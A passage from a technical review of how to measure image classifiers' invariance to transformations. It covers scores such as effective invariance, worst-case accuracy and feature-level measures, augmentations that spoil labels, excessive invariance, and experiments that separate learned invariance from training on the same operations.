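A developer can change a network's EI without changing its agreement. Multiplying the raw class scores by a positive constant before converting them to probabilities makes the network more or less confident but leaves every predicted class the same. The average EI can't exceed agreement and approaches it as confidence approaches 100%, so of two networks with the same agreement, the more overconfident one gets the higher EI.

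Deng and colleagues also tried a variant that gives 1 − |max p − max q| when the classes agree, which removes the penalty for confidence that is low but steady. They prefer EI partly because it tracked accuracy more closely across models on shifted test sets, but predicting accuracy is a different goal from measuring invariance. As a useful precaution when computing EI, they rotated pictures only by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which needs no interpolation, so blurred or jagged pixels could not affect the score.

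None of these comparisons between two outputs can detect a classifier that ignores its input. An example is the earlier program that returns "dog" for every picture, now with 100% confidence and a test set of ten equally common classes.

| Score | Needs labels | Result for the constant program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the transformed set | yes | 10% |
| Accuracy drop | yes | 0 points, the ideal value |
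| Accuracy ratio | yes | 1, the ideal value |
| Prediction agreement | no | 100%, the ideal value |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | no | 0, the ideal value |
| Effective invariance | no | 1, the ideal value |

Only accuracy shows that the program is useless, so clean accuracy should accompany any invariance score, even one that doesn't need labels. For a labelled set, the most informative report is probably agreement plus the four counts in the table for Models A and B, because the reader can work out both accuracies, the drop, the ratio and the standard error from the counts.

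### Average and worst cases

All the scores so far use one altered copy per picture, or an average over several. They estimate how the classifier does when chance picks the transformation. A worst-case score covers the whole set of transformations T and counts a picture as correct only if the classifier is right every time:

worst-case accuracy = (number of pictures with f(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every t in T) / n.

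Worst-case accuracy depends on which pictures the classifier gets wrong at each angle, so it can't be calculated from average results. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of pictures wrong at each of four angles. Worst-case accuracy is 95% if it gets the same pictures wrong every time, but 80% if it gets different pictures wrong at each angle. To calculate it, the tester needs to keep the results for each picture.

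Worst-case accuracy also depends on the size of the set of transformations, since adding more can lower it but never raise it. With a random policy such as AutoAugment, the tester must choose the number of draws. If every picture has a 5% chance of failing in each independent draw, average accuracy is 95%, but only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the pictures are classified correctly in every one of ten draws. If instead 5% of the pictures always fail and the rest never do, worst-case accuracy is 95% for any number of draws. A report of worst-case accuracy for a random policy therefore needs to include the number of draws.

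Manitest approaches the worst case from the other side. Instead of fixing the transformations and counting failures, Fawzi and Frossard look for the smallest transformation that changes the answer. For a picture x, the score is

Δ(x) = min d(e, τ) / ‖x‖ over all τ with f(x_τ) ≠ f(x),

where x_τ is the picture after transformation τ, e is the transformation that does nothing, d is a distance between transformations, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the picture's pixel values. The classifier's score is the average over many pictures. Since the formula compares one prediction with another, it needs no labels. The constant program never changes its answer, so it has no smallest transformation and its score is unlimited.

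To measure the distance d, Fawzi and Frossard follow a path of gradually transformed pictures from the original to the altered one and add up the small pixel differences along the way. The length of the shortest such path is d. Adding the shift to the rotation would be arbitrary, because pixels of shift and degrees of rotation have no common unit. Comparing the pixels of the two pictures directly doesn't work well either. Once a white digit on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, moving or turning it further hardly changes the pixel difference.

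To compute this score, they lay a grid over the possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for changes of scale. An algorithm works outwards from "no change", always testing the nearest untested point, and stops at the first one where the label changes. The computation grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, so the method suits families with up to about six. It is also designed for smooth geometric transformations, so it doesn't apply to Equalize, Posterize or the other colour and tone operations that make up most of AutoAugment's ImageNet policy.

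The choice of transformation family can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On handwritten digits, the scattering classifier beat the convolutional network for shifts, but the convolutional network was slightly ahead for combined rotation and scaling, 1.9 to 1.8. On small colour photographs, the smallest transformation that fooled a three-layer convolutional network was hardly visible for pictures with an average score or lower. Accuracy on randomly transformed pictures would reveal little of this, because a random draw seldom picks the small transformation that fools the network.

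Worst-case accuracy compares answers with labels, so, like other accuracy scores, it is a weak measure of whether a classifier gives the same answer to a picture and its altered copies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, measured it alongside a separate test of invariance. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some with a consistency loss, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs to a picture and its altered copy. They then rotated each test digit by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

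The invariance test pooled all the rotated copies of one class, such as the sevens. For each copy, it found the five copies with the most similar output probabilities, including the copy itself, and calculated the fraction that came from the same original picture. The score runs from 0.2, when a copy matches only itself, to 1, when all five come from the same picture.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst of five rotations | Invariance test |
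| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 99.20% | 28.90% | 0.21 |
| Originals and 60-degree copies | 98.99% | 93.64% | 0.58 |
| The same, with the penalty | 99.30% | 95.26% | 0.65 |
| Worst rotation at each step | 94.66% | 94.03% | 0.64 |
| The same, with the penalty | 99.35% | 98.82% | 0.93 |

The second and fifth rows differ by about 5 points in worst-case accuracy, but their invariance scores are 0.58 and 0.93. The gap in invariance was wider for contrast changes, including negatives. The corresponding networks scored 0.38 and 0.89 for invariance, with worst-case accuracies of 95.43% and 98.93%. Wang and colleagues conclude that augmentation without a penalty does not make a network fully invariant, even when its accuracy is high.

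Their evidence is not quite even-handed, because they tried nine penalty strengths and reported the one with the best worst-case accuracy. The invariance test is also stricter than a classifier needs. An ideal digit classifier would output 100% "seven" for every seven, whatever the handwriting. All the sevens would then be equally close to one another, and chance would determine which five copies were nearest. A low score may mean that the outputs change under rotation or that the network barely distinguishes between different sevens. The test seems to measure whether a network can still recognise the individual picture, which is closer to invariance of features than of answers.

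### Invariant answers and invariant features

A network can give stable answers even when its internal features vary, as Kvinge and colleagues proved. This matters because developers often keep a trained network's features and train a new final part for another task, and the new part may respond to variation that the old one ignored.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that testing a classifier's predictions cannot, in general, establish whether its features have a property such as invariance. The classifier can be written as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h computes the features and c, the head, turns them into a prediction. Many different pairs of h and c produce the same f. Sevetlidis calls the set of these pairs a fiber and shows that the predictions determine a property of the features only if every allowed pair in the fiber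 has that property.

Invariance fails this requirement in a simple way. Take a network whose features don't change when a picture is rotated, and add one more feature, q(x), that records the angle. Let the head ignore it:

new features: (h(x), q(x))

new head: c(u, v) = c(u).

The predictions are the same as before for every possible picture, but the features now change with the angle. Accuracy, agreement, divergence and effective invariance are all computed from predictions, so they are identical for the two networks.

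Sevetlidis built such pairs from real networks by adding features that carry information about the transformation. On CIFAR-10, the predictions stayed exactly the same, as they had to, but a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the transformation from the features rose from 59% to 79%. On STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes, it rose from 57% to 70%.

These networks are artificial, since nobody trains a classifier and then adds a feature for it to ignore, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does. A second experiment used networks trained in ordinary ways to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Five training methods reached similar test accuracies, from 87.7% to 89.0%, but the average distance between the features of a picture and its altered copy ranged from 0.28 to 0.44. Results for a single method varied by about 0.1 between training runs, so the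 smaller differences may be noise.

The proof also shows that stable outputs do imply stable features if the head never gives the same output for two different sets of features. A head that returns one of ten class names is far from meeting this condition, so showing that the features are invariant requires measuring them directly.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, propose a three-step method for this that also separates invariance from equivariance. A layer in a convolutional network outputs a stack of small maps, each with a number at every position.

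1. Arrange the layer's outputs for a batch of original pictures in a table with one row per position, and do the same for the altered pictures.
2. Simplify both tables by keeping only the main patterns, which account for 99% of the variation.
3. Find pairs of patterns, wᵢ from the originals and vᵢ from the altered copies, that rise and fall together as closely as possible. Call the correlation of each pair ρᵢ.

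With r pairs, the two scores are

equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|,

where the cosine is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that a dog moves from left to right. If the network's response to the dog also moves from left to right, the correlation is high, because the information is still there, but the patterns occupy different positions and the cosine is low. The layer then scores high on equivariance and low on invariance.

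To check the invariance and equivariance scores, they applied known transformations directly to a layer's output. Both scores were close to 1 when the output was unchanged and close to 0 with random data. With shifts, rotations and changes of scale, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance fell sharply. They then compared whole networks on images with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 in the last, where invariance was 0.14. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout.

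In the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in 100 classes, augmentation raised invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. These results suggest that augmentation makes the network discard some information about position and keep some in a more orderly form. Test accuracy can't distinguish between these two effects.

The invariance values look surprisingly low for networks that classify pictures well, but they don't measure the invariance of the network's final output. Many convolutional classifiers average each map over all positions just before the head, which removes much of the information about where things are. Lin and colleagues' scores require several positions, so they can't measure invariance that comes from this averaging. The published formula is also incomplete. It takes the cosine of two patterns after simplifying the two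 tables separately, which may leave them with different numbers of coordinates, so anyone who reimplements the score must first decide how to bring them into a common form.

The opposite mismatch also occurs: answers can be unstable although the features still contain everything needed to stabilise them. Eikenberry and colleagues call their approach post-training augmentation invariance, because it leaves the original network F frozen and trains only a small network E on top of it. Apart from constant factors, E minimises

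‖E(F(x)) − F(x)‖² + Σₖ ‖E(F(tₖ(x))) − F(x)‖²,

where t₁, t₂ and so on are random transformations of the picture. The first term keeps the features of the original picture where they were, and the second moves the features of its altered copies to the same place. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 58% to 86%, and the improvement for rotated pictures was similar in size. Since E has a single hidden layer and sees nothing but the features, the information about the object must have survived in them. The low accuracy before the repair came from a final classifier that had learned only from unaltered pictures.

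The first term guards against a failure like that of the constant program. If E only had to give a picture and its altered copies the same features, it could map every picture to a single point, making the features perfectly invariant but uninformative. In the experiments, training E with SimCLR, a standard method that pulls together the features of altered copies of the same picture, badly damaged the original features. A score for invariant features should therefore be paired with a measure of how well the features still distinguish different pictures, just as agreement should be paired with clean accuracy.

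Eikenberry and colleagues also define a score for features that takes classes into account, the collision rate. It is the share of altered pictures whose features lie closer to an unaltered picture of another class than to any unaltered picture of their own. Features can move a good deal without raising the rate if they stay nearest to the right class. But the collision rate can't detect a collapse either. If every picture maps to the same point, all distances are equal, so no altered picture lies closer to another class and the rate is 0, the ideal value. The collision rate also requires labels, unlike agreement or divergence.

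## When a transformation changes the right answer

A tester who counts a changed answer after a transformation against the classifier assumes that the right answer stayed the same. This applies even to scores that need no labels, such as prediction agreement and effective invariance. Several ordinary image operations can change the right answer.

### How an operation can spoil a label

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. If the test set keeps the label "6", a classifier that correctly answers "9" is marked wrong. AutoAugment's policies can't cause this error because they rotate images by at most 30 degrees. The Invert operation can cause a similar error when colour defines the class. It turns a red traffic light cyan, which is closer to green than to red.

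Other operations remove the evidence for the old answer without creating evidence for a new one. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large vertical shift can push the object out of the picture. Posterize can erase a fine mark. At its strongest AutoAugment setting it keeps 4 bits, which leaves 16 brightness levels in each colour channel, 16 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If two species of bird differ only in a pale wing stripe that is 10 steps brighter than the feathers around it, Posterize may remove the stripe.

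Yang and colleagues call an operation safe if it preserves the label, which depends on the data and the magnitude of the operation. Flipping is safe for most photographs but not for digits or text. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define the distinction for a single picture using an oracle o, which stands for a human judge or the true labelling rule. A change Δx to a picture x is a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and semantic otherwise. The same 100-pixel shift may therefore be a nuisance for a dog in the middle of the frame and semantic for a bee near the top edge.

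### Augment ambiguity

In *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show a training picture with a bee in its upper part. A vertical shift can remove the bee, but the training code still labels the picture "bee". In another of their examples, changes in brightness make an object look more like other classes than its own. They call this augment ambiguity.

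Their evidence comes from training a small convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, on ImageNet with stronger and stronger transformations, not from transformed test sets. Validation accuracy rose and then fell, and at magnitude 36 it was lower than with no augmentation. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive mathematical bounds with a similar trade-off. Transformations that move pictures further from their originals make a network depend less on its particular training examples, but they also move the training data further from the real data.

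In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues used pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They deliberately chose harsh operations (shifts, shears and Cutout) and applied two to each picture. A shift can move the picture by up to 30% of its width at magnitude 3, and out of view at magnitude 10.

To supply better labels, they used knowledge distillation, in which an already trained network (the teacher) assigns class probabilities to each altered picture. The network in training then minimises

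(error against the original label) + λ × (difference from the teacher's probabilities),

where λ sets the teacher's influence and the second term covers only the teacher's top few classes. If half of a bird is missing, the teacher should divide its probability among several similar birds. These divided probabilities are called soft labels.

| Magnitude | Error with original labels only | Error with soft labels added |
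| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 55.1% | 48.0% |

Soft labels reduce the error by 0.4 points without augmentation and by 7.1 points at magnitude 7, which fits the idea that the old labels become less reliable as the alterations get stronger. But a better label can't restore an object that two shifts have removed, and soft labels prevent only a small part of the increase in error. Between magnitudes 0 and 7, the error rises by 36.7 points without them and by 30 points with them.

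These results don't measure how often the published policies invalidate a label. Wei and colleagues describe pictures altered within AutoAugment's usual ranges as mostly safe. With AutoAugment's CIFAR policy, soft labels lowered the same type of network's error on CIFAR-100 from 17.1% to 16.2%. Distillation might have produced part of that gain even without ambiguous pictures.

### Two causes of an accuracy drop

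In a test set, spoiled labels lower accuracy however good the classifier is. Suppose that a transformation destroys the evidence in 10% of the pictures, and that a classifier labels 90% of the originals correctly. After the transformation, it is right on 85% of the pictures that are still recognisable and on 10% of the others, where it can only guess. Its accuracy is then

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%,

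a drop of 12.5 points. If the two groups of pictures were equally easy before the transformation, sensitivity accounts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points of the drop and destroyed evidence for 0.1 × 80 = 8 points. A tester who blames the whole drop on sensitivity exaggerates it almost threefold.

Destroyed evidence also distorts comparisons between classifiers. If a classifier gets only 60% of the originals right, its accuracy falls less on the ruined pictures, so they lower its overall accuracy by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points instead of 8. The better classifier can therefore look more sensitive to the transformation merely because it was more accurate on the originals.

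The two causes are hard to separate using classifiers alone. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) ran six well-known trained networks on increasingly tight crops of ImageNet pictures. On average, accuracy began to fall when the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. But for some classes the networks still did well with only 8%, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%.

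They use accuracy to measure whether the crop preserves the label, and conclude that the same crop preserves it for some classes but not others. But the networks could also just be more sensitive to cropping in some classes. Different network designs agreed on which classes suffered, and Cutout and colour changes gave similar patterns, which supports their interpretation. However, the networks were all trained on ImageNet and could share its weaknesses. To settle the question, someone would have to show the crops to people.

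### The same operation in different tasks

A transformation that preserves the label in one task can change it in another. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe images by attributes such as shape and colour, and choose one attribute as the label. On dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes, they first made shape the label and tested networks on colours missing from the training data. They then made colour the label and tested on unseen shapes. Recolouring an image changes the right answer only in the second task.

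They also studied RandAugment one operation at a time on six datasets. For each training picture, the code applied either the chosen operation or nothing. The test pictures came from conditions absent from training, such as a new hospital. No operation helped on every dataset. Invert improved results on dSprites and another synthetic dataset but worsened them on three others, including iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. Color helped on most datasets but worsened results on Camelyon17, which contains microscope pictures of tissue from several hospitals.

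The Camelyon17 result is surprising because some colour differences in these images are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Different hospitals' equipment can stain cells differently, so one might expect training on altered colours to help at a new hospital. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a network wastes capacity on augmentations that don't resemble real variation in the data. Colour may also carry part of the evidence for the diagnosis. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since it measured accuracy after training, not whether a pathologist would still give the recoloured image the same label. Since AutoAugment's ImageNet policy consists mostly of colour and tone operations, a pathologist should check some of the images it produces before anyone uses the policy to test a tissue classifier.

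### Classes that lose from augmentation

Even within one task, accuracy on some classes can fall when average accuracy rises. In their main experiments, Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random crops of varying strength and averaged the results over 20 training runs. As the smallest permitted crop shrank from 100% to 8% of the picture, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%. Introducing random crops also cut accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The harm could carry over to other tasks. When they reused the features learned on ImageNet to classify species, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

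A statistical test found that 4.5% of the 1,000 classes did worse with crops at the 95% confidence level, and 2.6% at the 99% level. The stricter figure is better evidence, because chance alone could flag about 5% of classes at the 95% level but only about 1% at the 99% level. The effect also depends on the network, since the test flagged at most 0.1% of classes for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design.

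Balestriero and colleagues give one possible reason why augmentation lowered accuracy on some classes: it can change the right answer for a training picture while the label stays the same. They prove that when this happens, a network that fits all the old labels perfectly must learn something other than the true labelling rule. But this can't explain why weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and doesn't alter any pictures, also lowered accuracy on some classes.

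Part of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's original labels. Each picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects, and some classes are almost identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored networks with ReaL labels, a revised set in which human annotators could accept several labels for one picture. For the 50 classes that crops had harmed most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. Some shrinkage is expected because these classes were chosen using the original labels and then scored with the new ones. But the number of classes losing more than 4 points, counted separately under each set of labels, also fell from 83 to 37. For "barn spider", the strongest crops gave the highest accuracy under the new labels.

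Much of the remaining harm comes from crops that make one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may contain only a wheel, but the training label is still "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for pictures of wheels. This is a problem only because "wheel" is also a class. Whether a label is still correct after a crop can therefore depend on the other classes as well as on the picture. Among the confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, about 53% were between similar objects such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% between things that often appear together, 16% between nearly identical classes, and 10% between unrelated ones such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

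This explains why the classes that crops harmed, such as "wheel" in this example, did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for classes that the network had begun to predict by mistake, such as "car". When they adjusted 50 classes, accuracy on the harmed group rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.7%. With the earlier remedy, accuracy on the harmed group was only 43.0%.

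*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines augmentation that combines pictures, so the result may have two right answers. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes. The same calculation would work on a transformed test set. If the best and worst classes are 40 points apart on the originals and 65 points apart on the transformed copies, the average drop hides a large difference between classes, and a tester should check the worst classes for labels that the transformation has made wrong.

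### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier can also give the same answer after a change that should have altered it, a fault called excessive invariance. Kirichenko and colleagues describe how training on cropped images can cause it. A crop of a picture labelled "academic gown" may keep only the mortarboard, the flat cap worn at graduation. The trained network is then biased towards "academic gown" even when a picture shows a mortarboard alone. A test set built with the same crops and the old labels would count that wrong answer as correct.

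Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version with a network F that can run backwards. F turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, so no information is lost. A few of these numbers, one for each class, decide the answer; call them s. The classifier ignores the rest, n. They took s from one picture and n from another, and computed

x* = F⁻¹(s from picture 1, n from picture 2).

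The resulting image looks like picture 2, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities as picture 1 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network classified images about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, had the same weakness. To show this, the researchers adjusted the pixels of one picture until its class scores approximately matched those of another.

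In a simpler experiment, a network had to classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, so the correct answer could be calculated. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the prediction. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy on ordinary test data and still have severe excessive invariance.

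Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which encourages a network to find features that predict the label but not to use all of them. To fix this, they train a second classifier to guess the class from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make that guess fail. The constructed pictures show which information the original networks ignored, but not how often this causes mistakes on real photographs.

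Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, report that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction. This makes sense if the perturbations permitted in training include some that alter the true label, because the classifier then learns to ignore those too.

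A transformed test set that keeps every label can't detect excessive invariance, because a classifier that completely ignores the altered feature makes the same predictions before and after the transformation. Accuracy on the original test set sometimes reveals the problem, as when a classifier that ignores orientation confuses 6s and 9s. But if nearly every gown in the test set appears with a mortarboard, a classifier that looks only for the mortarboard loses almost no accuracy.

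### Checking the labels, and what it costs

The most direct check on a transformed test set is to show people the same altered pictures and ask them to choose from the same classes. If human accuracy is H on the originals and H′ on the altered copies, the drop H − H′ roughly estimates how much the transformation reduces accuracy by destroying evidence. The tester can compare it with the classifier's drop, A − A′, but learns more by removing the pictures that most people can't identify and recalculating A and A′ on the rest.

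Having people check the altered pictures takes a lot of work. If 10% of altered pictures are unrecognisable, an estimate of that share from a sample of 400 has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. Getting this precision for each of the 20 distinct sub-policies in AutoAugment's ImageNet policy would take 8,000 pictures, or 24,000 answers with three judges per picture. The judges would also have to learn all 1,000 classes. Even then, human accuracy isn't a strict upper limit for a classifier, because people can also be confused by a strange colour or angle and may miss details that the classifier uses.

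A magnitude sweep tests each operation at several strengths and needs no human judges. Almost every label is still correct after a rotation of 2 degrees, so a drop in accuracy at that angle must come from the model's sensitivity to rotation. At higher magnitudes, sensitivity and incorrect labels both contribute to the drop, and the accuracy curve alone can't show where the labels begin to fail. The sweep can still save work by showing which magnitudes people should check.

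Testers can exclude operations that could change the correct label for particular classes, for example by never recolouring traffic lights. Classes are then tested with different operations, so their accuracy drops are no longer comparable. Testers also have to check each operation against the whole list of classes, because it could turn an image of one class into an image of another. They may also exclude an operation that would have exposed a real weakness.

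Relabelling keeps more of the pictures. Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as changing "6" to "9" after a half turn. In other cases, people have to decide which labels are still acceptable. ReaL labels are only a partial solution because the annotators judged unaltered pictures, and a crop may remove one of the objects they listed. A teacher network's soft labels are easy to produce, but they are much less suitable for testing than for training, because the test would penalise a classifier for disagreeing with another network that may itself have misclassified the transformed picture.

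To detect excessive invariance, the test must include transformations that should change the classifier's output. For each original image, the tester can make one copy that keeps the label and one that changes it, such as a 6 tilted by 10 degrees and the same 6 turned by 180 degrees. The classifier gets credit only if it outputs "6" for the original, "6" for the tilted copy and "9" for the turned one. A program that always outputs "6" would get a perfect score for agreement on the tilted copies but a zero on this test.

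Such tests are easy to build from computer-drawn datasets like dSprites, where the tester can choose the attributes. With photographs, someone has to make a realistic edit, such as removing the gown but leaving the cap, and people have to confirm that the right answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues' method can generate altered pictures automatically, but it tailors them to one network's weaknesses, so the pictures wouldn't give a fair comparison between classifiers.

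## Learned invariance or practice on the same transformations

A classifier can do well on a transformed test set because it handles such changes in general, or because its developer trained it on the same operations. The second explanation is a particular concern for tests built from AutoAugment, because developers also use that policy for training. Training with AutoAugment exposes a network to every operation in the test at the same strengths, so the network's score mainly shows that the training worked.

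An experimenter has to control the training data to tell the two explanations apart. The main such experiments described here date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. The effects may be larger or smaller in newer models, but the researchers knew exactly which images their networks had trained on, which is rarely possible with newer models.

### Crossing training recipes with test operations

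The controlled design is a grid in which each row is a network of the same type, trained on the same photographs but with a different augmentation recipe, and each column is one test operation at one magnitude. Four rows are enough for rotation. The accuracies here are invented.

| Training recipe | Upright | Rotated 20 degrees | Rotated 60 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 88% | 58% | 20% |
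| Basic crops and flips | 93% | 67% | 24% |
| Policy without Rotate | 95% | 73% | 28% |
| Full policy | 96% | 91% | 46% |

The first row shows how well the network handles rotation with only its architecture and training on the original photographs. The second row adds the crops and flips that nearly every developer uses. The third row is the most important because its network was trained on every operation in the policy except the one being tested, so any improvement over the second row has transferred from other operations.

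At 20 degrees, the accuracy drops in the four rows are 30, 26, 22 and 5 points. If d is the drop for a given recipe, then

transfer = d(basic) − d(policy without Rotate) = 26 − 22 = 4 points

practice = d(policy without Rotate) − d(full policy) = 22 − 5 = 17 points.

Most of the apparent invariance in this example therefore comes from practice on rotation itself. Raw accuracies would exaggerate the transfer, because accuracy at 20 degrees rises by 6 points between the second and third rows, but accuracy on upright pictures also rises by 2 points.

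The 60-degree column tests generalisation to angles outside the training range, since AutoAugment never rotates a picture by more than 30 degrees. Training on smaller angles reduces the drop here too, but it is still 50 points with the full policy. A tester who looked only at the 20-degree column would conclude that this network is nearly invariant to rotation.

A network trained without Rotate may still get some practice at rotation from ShearX and ShearY, because slanting a picture slightly along one axis and then the other can turn it by a small angle. It is therefore safer to leave out a whole family of related operations than just one. The experimenter also has to decide whether to replace the missing operations, since fewer training pictures are changed without a replacement, while adding one gives the network more practice on it.

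The grid also requires many training runs. RandAugment has 13 operations that change the image, so leaving out each in turn and adding the three other recipes takes 16 networks, or 48 if each is trained three times. Nobody can build the grid for a finished model whose training images are unknown.

Training on a transformation does not guarantee success on it either. Bouchacourt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained with rotations and shifts still failed on test images altered in the same ways. A poor score after such training therefore shows that the network lacks even the narrow form of invariance.

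### Shifts in convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, nearly fills in such a grid for one operation, translation. In the main experiments, Gunasekar placed each CIFAR photograph, 32 pixels wide, on a canvas 48 pixels wide, filled with the average colour of the training set. The photograph stayed in the centre during training. For testing, Gunasekar moved it to each of the 289 (17 × 17) possible positions, up to 8 pixels from the centre in each direction.

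This avoids two problems with simpler shift tests. The whole photograph stays in the frame, so shifting it removes no information. The canvas also looks the same in training and testing, whereas some earlier researchers had added borders only to the test pictures, which made them unfamiliar for a reason other than the shift. The code then enlarged every canvas to 224 pixels, so a one-pixel shift moved the picture by nearly 5 pixels at the network's input.

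The networks came from three families. The convolutional ones were versions of ResNet-18. CaiT is a vision transformer. ResMLP is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a general-purpose network that has no sliding filters and so no built-in treatment of shifts. Each trained from scratch with four recipes:

- no augmentation;
- basic augmentation, meaning random flips and crops that move the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction;
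- an advanced pipeline, which adds RandAugment, random erasing of a rectangle, and MixUp (blending two pictures and their labels);
- the advanced pipeline without crops, shifts or shears.

These are the accuracies on centred CIFAR-10 pictures, each the median of three runs.

| Network | None | Basic | Advanced, no shifts | Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 90.85% | 96.10% | 96.35% | 97.74% |
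| ResNet-18, group normalisation | 91.48% | 95.96% | 96.06% | 98.03% |
| ResNet-18, antialiased | 92.55% | 95.63% | 96.98% | 97.77% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 77.58% | 87.69% | 95.09% | 97.25% |
| ResMLP | 79.99% | 87.73% | 91.90% | 96.03% |

The best convolutional network leads the transformer by 15 points without augmentation, but by less than 1 point with the advanced pipeline. On CIFAR-100, the pipeline raises the transformer's accuracy from 43.43% to 82.46%, and that of ResNet-18 with batch normalisation from 67.62% to 82.98%. Augmentation can thus make up for most of what the transformer's architecture lacks.

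Moving the test pictures gives a similar result. For ResNet-18, the best and worst accuracies over the 289 positions were as follows.

| Version and recipe | Best position | Worst position | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation, none | 90.85% | 81.82% | 9.03 points |
| Group normalisation, none | 91.48% | 87.97% | 3.51 points |
| Group normalisation, basic | 95.96% | 95.63% | 0.33 points |

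So even a convolutional network's architecture does not make it invariant to shifts. Part of the loss probably comes from batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages saved during training. These may no longer fit once the picture has moved. The loss was much smaller with group normalisation, which computes the averages from each picture. The antialiased version, which blurs the internal maps before shrinking them, also did better than the standard one.

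Without augmentation, the transformer and the MLP showed large drops after shifts of only one or two pixels, and drops of 30% to 50% at the worst positions. The advanced pipeline made all the networks robust over most of the canvas. ResMLP remained the weakest and began to fall behind once the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to 10 to 12 pixels.

Practice on small shifts carried over to larger ones. The crops moved training pictures by at most 4 pixels in each direction, but the convolutional networks were robust to shifts of 8. In another experiment, crops that moved pictures by only one pixel made these networks almost perfectly robust to 8-pixel shifts. Gunasekar calls this meta-generalisation. It has limits in the other two families. On TinyImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs in 200 classes, shifts went up to 16 pixels in each direction, a total of 32. The convolutional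 networks were robust over the whole range, CaiT up to a total of 20 pixels and ResMLP up to 14, compared with a total of at most 8 in training.

The recipe without shifts is a better test of whether training on some transformations makes a network robust to others. Its colour changes, rotations and blended pictures raised the transformer's accuracy on centred pictures from 77.58% to 95.09%, but did not significantly improve its robustness to shifts. The MLP also became much more accurate without a significant gain in robustness to shifts. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks became more robust to shifts without training on them, but the effect was not consistent across datasets, and Gunasekar warns that it may be spurious.

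This is almost the third row of the grid, but the removal was incomplete. RandAugment still rotated the pictures, and rotating a 32-pixel picture by 10 degrees moves the middle of each edge by nearly 3 pixels. The transformer and the MLP gained little even with this movement, which strengthens the conclusion for them. For the convolutional networks, the movement could also explain the apparent transfer.

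The study also measures accuracy, which doesn't show how a network succeeds. Gunasekar points out that a network could learn a separate cat detector for every position and still do well. In the best case in the table, though, accuracy is 95.96% in the best position and 95.63% in the worst, so at least 91.6% of the pictures must get the same answer in both. For batch normalisation without augmentation, that minimum is only 72.7%.

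### Training on one change and testing on another

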